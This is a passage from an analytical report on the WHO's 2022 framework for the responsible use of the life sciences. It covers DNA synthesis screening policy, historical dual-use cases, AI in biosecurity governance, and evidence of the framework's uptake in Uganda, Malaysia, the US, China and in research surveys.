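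For American laboratories with federal funding, this policy settles the choice of supplier, the first problem in the WHO's scenario. It might also have stopped the second student, depending on how thoroughly suppliers must verify customers, but NIST has not yet written those standards. The policy does not cover laboratories with only private funding, and a later administration could change it because it is not a law. NTI wants Congress to extend screening to all suppliers by combining two pending bills, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197.

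Several biosecurity experts welcomed the policy with reservations, according to the Chinese news report *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026). Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted that NIST would have enough money for the work. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expected a heavy load for institutional biosafety officers, on whom the WHO's scenario also relies. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out that the policy applies only within the United States and argued for more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness as well.

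The policy may still have effects abroad. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, examines parallel efforts in the United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand, and argues that even without a treaty, foreign suppliers may adopt screening to keep access to the American market. Her prediction predates the November policy, but it describes a more forceful route to a common standard than the WHO's voluntary one.

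### Three real cases

Annex 2 covers real research rather than invented cases. In 2002 the journal *Science* published a paper on the first chemical synthesis of a virus (poliovirus). The US Defense Department had funded the work, and no outside body had reviewed its ethics beforehand. The lead researcher later wrote that the editors had demanded that his team remove the manuscript's discussion of ethics and security. *Science* defended its decision to publish by saying that the paper had passed the usual peer review. The case shows that a project can pass every routine check if none of the checks covers misuse.

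Later reforms included a 2003 statement by journal editors and a US advisory board on biosecurity. But in 2022 the WHO found that the board had not met since January 2020, and that US policies at the time would not have covered the poliovirus work because the virus was not on their lists.

The reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus, published in 2005, had much closer oversight. Two committees approved the project in advance, only one scientist could enter the laboratory during the reconstruction, and he agreed to go into quarantine if infected. The US advisory board voted unanimously for publication. Critics still thought that the benefits were poorly defined and that studying a less dangerous virus might have answered the same questions. The WHO replies that the work revealed a mechanism not previously seen in influenza viruses, but concedes that researchers might have found it in another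 virus with the right search. Careful safety measures and a proper review did not settle whether the benefits justified the risk. The US government also added the virus to its list of controlled agents only after the research was published.

The Nipah virus case is about fieldwork, which an institution would miss if it oversaw only laboratory work. Researchers in Bangladesh monitor bats for this virus, which can cause fatal brain inflammation in people. They can collect samples without touching the bats, or catch and handle them, which gives better data but puts the team at greater risk. The WHO notes that its laboratory manual covers sampling during outbreaks, but that more specific international guidance is needed for sampling at other times. At a minimum, it suggests medical monitoring of staff, adequate protective equipment and no more sampling trips than are needed to collect the data.

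### Artificial intelligence

The 2022 framework covers AI only briefly. The WHO warns that someone could misuse AI drug discovery tools to identify toxic molecules. It also mentions the role of AI in cyberwarfare, including the automated production of fake videos and text. Otherwise, AI appears mostly in lists of fields that are converging with biology. None of the seven scenarios centers on AI. The closest is the mutational scanning case, in which one researcher designs antibodies by computer, but its questions concern publication and oversight of the partnership. AI developers are not one of the ten stakeholder groups, so a company that builds a biological AI model has only the general private sector checklist to follow.

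The research literature was thin too. Undheim (2024), in *The whack-a-mole governance challenge for AI-enabled synthetic biology*, reviewed 204 sources and found only five papers on the implications for synthetic biology of generative AI, which produces new text or designs. Fewer than half of the peer-reviewed papers explicitly discussed AI's impact. Undheim noted that earlier thinking about biorisk assumed only highly advanced laboratories could develop pathogens, and saw wider access to expert knowledge as a reason to re-examine that assumption.

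As of late 2026, AI can predict the structure of proteins and design new ones. This is useful for medicine, but it makes DNA suppliers less able to be confident that an unfamiliar order is safe. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes one response, SynthID Bio, a proof of concept in which Google DeepMind showed that developers can watermark AI-generated proteins without impairing their function. Its value will depend on how many developers adopt it. NTI's proposals for Congress include testing screening systems against AI-designed sequences.

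Governance proposals have also become more specific. In *Deterrence by Resilience*, Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026) make separate recommendations for general-purpose AI models, specialized biological AI tools and biological data. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (2026) argues for giving at least as much attention to how AI can help biosecurity as to how it threatens it. The WHO's method can accommodate both views because step 1 covers benefits as well as risks, but the framework includes no worked example for an AI model.

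The WHO calls the framework a living document and planned to evaluate new science and users' experience between 2025 and 2027, three to five years after publication. A scenario about an AI design tool would be an obvious addition. A country that needs one sooner can write its own in the format of Annex 1, with questions for the tool's developer, the laboratory that uses its designs and the company that makes the DNA.

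## Who has used the framework and what is known of its effect

Uptake of the framework has taken four forms: follow-up by the WHO itself, national pilots, changes in law or policy, and citation by researchers. Workshops are evidence that someone has promoted the framework, and citations that researchers found it worth mentioning, but neither establishes that it affects how people do research. That would require a rule or decision that came out differently because of the framework, and so far there is very little evidence of this.

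### What the WHO has done since publication

In January 2023 the WHO held a workshop in Nairobi on putting the framework into practice in Africa. Hearty covered it for the news site Science Africa and reported figures that an officer of the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention took from an index of health security. Of the African Union's member states, 66% had no biosafety policies, almost 81% had no biosecurity policies, and none had general oversight of dual-use research of concern.

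The WHO then appointed a Technical Advisory Group, known as TAG-RULS DUR, whose 20 members serve in a personal capacity for two years. According to the WHO's *Technical Advisory Group on the Responsible Use of the Life Sciences*, they advise the organization on biorisks, gaps in governance and priorities. They can also advise on a reporting mechanism, but only if the WHO asks. Their functions do not include assessing countries. The group first met on 24 January 2024. The WHO lists reports of five meetings, the latest from January 2025, and the group was still contributing to WHO publications a year later.

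The WHO Academy, the organization's training arm, offers an online course on dual-use research. According to IAP's *New WHO Online Course on Dual-Use Research*, it takes about three hours, requires no prior knowledge, comes in several languages and includes case studies. IAP does not say how many people have completed it.

In September 2025 WHO met major journal publishers, editors and a preprint publisher. WHO's *Governance of dual-use research* summarizes their current practices, which include declarations by authors, expert review and ways to escalate difficult manuscripts. The participants disagreed about definitions and worried about alternative publication routes. These routes limit what any one editor can do, because authors may be able to publish elsewhere what a journal has turned down. The participants also wanted more uniform methods of assessment, although the framework had given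 editors a checklist in 2022.

In its February 2026 questions and answers, WHO urges governments to allocate adequate resources to training and to spreading the framework, and lists a Biorisk Implementation and Evaluation Tool (BRIET) as forthcoming. Two months later, WHO reported that Malaysia had used the tool at a national workshop. BRIET is a self-assessment in which a country reviews its capacities, looks for gaps and decides what to do first. It could supply some of the indicators missing from step 6, though governments have reasons to rate themselves too favorably.

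BRIET evaluates countries, not the framework. The WHO promised a separate review of the framework for 2025 to 2027. Neither the February document nor the account of the Malaysian workshop mentions this review, though the WHO has until the end of 2027 to complete it.

In 2024, Member States adopted resolution WHA77.7 on strengthening laboratory biological risk management at the World Health Assembly, the WHO's governing body. The resolution gives the subject political backing, but it is a recommendation, and it focuses on laboratories, while the framework covers more.

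### The Uganda pilot

After the Nairobi workshop, Uganda volunteered to pilot the framework. The Office of the Prime Minister coordinated the pilot. Global Affairs Canada, which had also funded the drafting of the framework, paid for it. According to WHO's *Piloting of the global guidance framework for the responsible use* (2024), the pilot was meant to determine whether the framework was feasible, appropriate, relevant and applicable in Uganda. The main activities ran from October 2023 to March 2024.

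The organizers first surveyed 36 organizations in four regions, chosen deliberately rather than at random. They included government agencies, universities, healthcare providers, drug companies and community groups. More than 90% did life-science research, mostly on health. Eighty percent were not at all familiar with the framework, and another 14% were only slightly familiar with it. Most had biosafety officers and measures such as restricted access to biological materials, but over half reported a low understanding of dual-use research.

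WHO reports that 83% of respondents believed their organizations had projects that qualified as dual-use research, although the concept was new to most of them. The survey question was actually about dual-use research of concern (DURC), a narrower class. The US National Institutes of Health had designated only a tiny fraction of its projects as DURC. The first figure counts respondents and the second counts projects, but the gap is so wide that the Ugandan respondents were probably using a very loose definition. A ministry that drew up an inventory from such answers would have to screen the projects again.

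Three workshops followed:

- **21 to 23 November 2023.** About 80 people from health, agriculture, the environment, defence and other sectors drafted a road map. WHO's *Uganda takes the lead* (2023) records their view that the framework addressed their concerns, and that missing legislation and limited funds would hold it back.
- **6 to 7 March 2024.** Thirty technical specialists revised the road map and worked out who should do what.
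- **15 March 2024.** About 50 senior officials and other leaders met to secure political support.

The March specialists produced the most concrete result, a list of nearly thirty bodies and groups with a role for each. For example, the trade ministry would handle export controls, the revenue authority would regulate imports of equipment and reagents, and the Uganda National Council for Science and Technology would make sure that ethics and biosafety committees considered dual use. At the last meeting, the science minister, Monica Musenero, took charge of adapting the framework to Uganda. She gave the technical lead to the government's chief scientist, who would work with the national council, according to ReliefWeb's *High level stakeholders’ sensitization Meeting Report*.

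Of the six steps, Uganda did much of step 3 and part of step 1, and started step 4 with its road map. The organizers explained the whole procedure to participants, but the pilot did not reach implementation because the budget covered only introducing the framework and raising awareness of it. WHO does not report anyone applying the three-part test to a research project.

Guidance alone cannot close most of the gaps that the pilot found. Uganda had no law on biosafety and biosecurity, although a bill was in preparation, and outside partners paid for most of the existing work. Scientists received no training in biosafety and biosecurity before they started their jobs. Participants also worried about wildlife research, where regulation was weak, and about unchecked research by herbalists and do-it-yourself biologists.

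The final road map has five objectives, including creating a steering committee, a technical working group and a set of performance indicators. Officials also proposed making the WHO course a condition for approval of research protocols, which an assessor could easily verify. A press release carried by ThePrint, an Indian news site, had predicted that the framework would be fully in operation by 2025, but in its final report the WHO still described the working group as planned. After the pilot, in August 2024, a speaker presented the framework at a workshop on protecting laboratories from cyberattacks, according to the Uganda Virus Research Institute (UVRI).

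WHO reports that the pilot "significantly heightened" awareness of dual-use risks and that this led to safer research practices, but it describes no second survey that could show either. The pilot was supposed to find out whether the framework suited Uganda and whether it had changed any decisions. The questionnaire asked about both, but the report omits the responses. So few respondents were familiar with the framework that their answers might have meant little anyway. The team that wrote the report included WHO staff and Ugandan officials, one of whom, Maxwell Otim Onapa, also sits on the advisory group. The report is a useful record of what a country has to organize, but it provides only weak evidence that the pilot improved safety.

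### Malaysia and India

Malaysia started with the evaluation tool, BRIET. At the workshop in Kuala Lumpur, government agencies, academics and companies used it to map the country's research, rules and workforce skills (WHO, *Malaysia advances responsible use of life sciences through national RULS workshop*, 2026). Their findings were to go into a national report on the current situation, followed by national policies on DURC, stronger institutional oversight and methods for weighing risks against benefits.

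Malaysia's sequence is better than Uganda's in one respect, because starting with a structured assessment gives it a baseline for later comparison. WHO presents the workshop as a step from framework to implementation, but the policies were still plans when WHO wrote this.

The evidence of use is weaker for India. WHO's *Harnessing innovation and fostering responsible use of life sciences* (2025) describes an online briefing for 66 laboratory scientists and experts in December 2024. The briefing promoted the framework, but it does not show that India applies it.

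### Laws and policies since 2022

Uganda and Malaysia are the clearest examples of governments that openly draw on the framework. When the WHO described their work, the two governments had not yet made the legal changes they wanted. If Uganda passes its bill, the framework could be only part of the reason, because the government was already working on biosafety legislation.

The United States has changed its rules most, and it seems to have done so independently of the framework. In 2024 the government issued a policy that combined oversight of DURC with oversight of pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential (those that research has made more dangerous). The policy applied to federally funded research and had explicit categories, but Ruihan Zhang points out in *A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern* (2026) that it left gaps for privately funded work. The policy never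 took full effect. The May 2025 executive order that unsettled the rules on DNA screening also overrode this policy, and in July 2026 the White House replaced the policy with the funding bans described earlier.

The 2024 policy and its successor both came after the WHO framework, but the timing alone doesn't show that the framework influenced them. The outcomes in the new policy closely follow the American list of 2004, and American policy may even have influenced the framework. Enkai Zhang (2026) writes in *China's regulatory regime for medical biotechnology* that the WHO built its framework mainly on American experience, though this probably understates the WHO's other sources, which included its own work on genome editing.

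Most of China's rules are older than the framework, although some drew on earlier WHO and American guidance. In 1985 the government classified stored microbes using risk groups from the WHO's laboratory biosafety manual and its American counterpart. It regulated genetic engineering from 1993 and introduced export controls on dual-use biological agents in 2002. After the SARS epidemic and related laboratory infections, it issued a comprehensive regulation on pathogen laboratories in 2004. Enkai Zhang attributes these changes to incidents abroad, disease outbreaks and ethical controversies. A general Biosecurity Law took effect in 2021, and in 2025 China repealed the 1993 measures on genetic engineering.

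The framework shapes how Enkai Zhang describes China's system. He divides it into biosafety, biosecurity and oversight of dual-use research, and takes his definition of dual-use research from the WHO. The Chinese term *shengwu anquan* is much broader and also covers epidemics, invasive species and biological weapons. An assessor who compared Chinese law with the framework term by term could therefore easily misjudge what the law lacks. Zhang's list of weaknesses includes unclear regulatory boundaries, converging technologies and public engagement, all of which the framework addresses.

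### Citation by researchers

Researchers have adopted the WHO's vocabulary more readily than governments have adopted its procedure. Some of the literature comes from people close to the framework. *Oversight of Dual-Use Research* (Guraiib, Ross and colleagues, 2024) discusses what role ethics committees should play. Its co-author Anna Laura Ross heads the WHO unit responsible for the framework. *Building Trust Through Transparency in Biorisk Management* (Madad and Lentzos, 2024) discusses the advisory group's meeting in Geneva. Madad is a member of that group, and Lentzos was rapporteur for the working group on the nine values. Such papers help spread the framework but are not independent evidence of its influence.

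Ruihan Zhang goes further than citation and uses the framework as one basis for a complete national programme. The paper has eleven recommendations in three phases:

| Phase | Main tasks |
|---|---|
| First 12 months | Set up national governance, screening of research by institutions, and disease surveillance |
| 12 to 36 months | Introduce laboratory management systems, emergency plans, worker protection, risk communication and safeguards against misuse by insiders |
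| After 36 months | Add checks on the cybersecurity of laboratories, safeguards for publication, and international learning |

The timetable is the most useful addition, since the WHO's steps don't specify what a government should do in the first year and what can wait. Zhang also puts more emphasis on health workers and emergency responders. But the full programme assumes that a country has publicly funded research institutions and at least one high-containment laboratory or equivalent, and poorer countries would have to introduce it gradually.

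Zhang reports that five of the eleven recommendations rest on agreement among official frameworks and professional guidance, three on a mixture of such guidance and empirical studies, and three mainly on Zhang's own synthesis. All three tasks for the first year are in the first group. Agreement among several bodies is a reason to consider a national committee, but it doesn't show that countries with committees have fewer accidents. Zhang also developed the review from master's coursework and did not keep complete records of the original search, so nobody can fully reproduce the search.

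### A survey of scientists

Greene, Relman and Palmer (2025) use the framework's definition of biorisk management in *Unmet Expectations*. Their survey can't be used to test the framework, because they collected the answers in January and February 2022, seven months before the WHO published the final text.

Greene and colleagues invited 347 people from life-science departments at one leading American research university. Participants had to confirm that they worked in a laboratory that directly manipulates DNA or RNA. Of the 183 who responded, they excluded 56 for answering too quickly or failing attention checks, leaving 127. They randomly assigned participants to questions about laboratory accidents, deliberate misuse of biological agents, or the release of information that others could misuse. A smaller group answered separate questions, including which targets of harm they had ever considered.

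The study mainly compared how often participants considered a risk with how often they thought a typical scientist in their field should. The first two rows of the table count participants who considered the risk at least as often as they thought a typical scientist should.

| | Accidents | Deliberate misuse | Release of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faculty who met their standard | 3 of 6 | 1 of 7 | 4 of 6 |
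| Other researchers who met their standard | 4 of 19 | 1 of 24 | 4 of 22 |
| Participants with formal training on the risk | 70% | 13% | 7% |
| Participants who felt unofficially responsible for considering it | 71% | 82% | 93% |

Although nearly everyone felt responsible for the risk of releasing dangerous information, hardly anyone had any training in it (last two rows). Most participants also said that their laboratory meetings never or almost never covered misuse or information risks, and only seven thought that career pressures encouraged scientists to consider any of these risks. These answers give some support to the WHO's emphasis on education, and to its question about protecting the careers of researchers who decide not to publish.

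Participants also expected information risks to become more of a burden as a project went on, with the average rating rising from 2.39 out of 5 at the design stage to 3.29 at writing and publication. An institution that waits for the journal to raise dual use therefore leaves the issue until the stage when participants expected it to be most burdensome.

The groups are very small, especially the faculty group. Greene and colleagues warn against generalizing to other countries or to laboratories outside universities. The survey measures attitudes and self-reported habits, not safety or the framework's effect. It might still serve as a baseline if someone repeated it at the same university.

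### Whether voluntary guidance is enough

The main objection to the framework is that voluntary guidance without standards, money or enforcement changes little. Smith and Kamradt-Scott made a similar complaint about the WHO's approach in 2014, and Ruihan Zhang lists "No enforcement mechanism" as the 2022 framework's limitation. The WHO replies that countries differ too much for a single rule, and that the framework is a starting point for each to adapt.

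Uganda's pilot suggests that the critics are right about money. The government was willing, a minister took charge and the participants knew what they wanted to do, but the pilot did not get past awareness-raising because funds ran short. At the last meeting, officials agreed only to start discussing domestic funding. The WHO's 2026 advice that governments find adequate resources does not help a country that has already tried to find them.

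The complaint about standards is only partly fair. The International Organization for Standardization has had a standard for laboratory biorisk management, ISO 35001, since 2019, and laboratories can ask outside auditors to check whether they meet it. ISO's *Implementation guidance for biorisk management for laboratories and other related organizations* (2026) explains how to meet the standard's requirements and adds none of its own. A country could adopt the standard alongside the framework, though Ruihan Zhang warns that certification may be expensive. There is still no standard for weighing the risks and benefits of dual-use research, the decision on which panels most need help.

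Enforcement is harder to judge. Uganda was already bound by the Biological Weapons Convention and by Security Council resolution 1540, which requires national laws. Yet in 2023 a WHO-led evaluation found that Uganda had no comprehensive legal framework for biosafety and biosecurity. Since these binding duties had not produced the legislation, making the WHO framework binding probably would not have either. Rules seem to have more force when a national authority can withhold something researchers need, such as a grant in the United States or a permit in Germany. This supports the WHO's view that governments have to act, but it also suggests that the WHO deserves little credit when they do.

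The WHO is also right that countries differ. GAO's *Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2026), an audit for the US Congress, compared official documents from ten members of the G20 group of major economies with ten components of American laboratory guidance, such as risk assessment, training and inventories. The documents varied widely in how closely they matched the guidance. Nine of the ten had comparable provisions on at least one component, and those of Australia, Canada and China also matched most of the extra precautions for high-risk agents.

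But the audit also undermines the WHO's argument, because it shows that very different countries can be checked against a short list of common components. Each country could meet such a minimum through a statute, a licence or a funding condition. However, GAO did not examine whether governments enforce their documents, and a list based on American practice could be too demanding for a country with few laboratories. Still, the differences between countries are a better argument against uniform laws than against a common minimum.

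If countries publish their BRIET results and repeat the assessment a few years later, preferably with outside reviewers, the WHO would have the before-and-after comparison that it did not get from Uganda.
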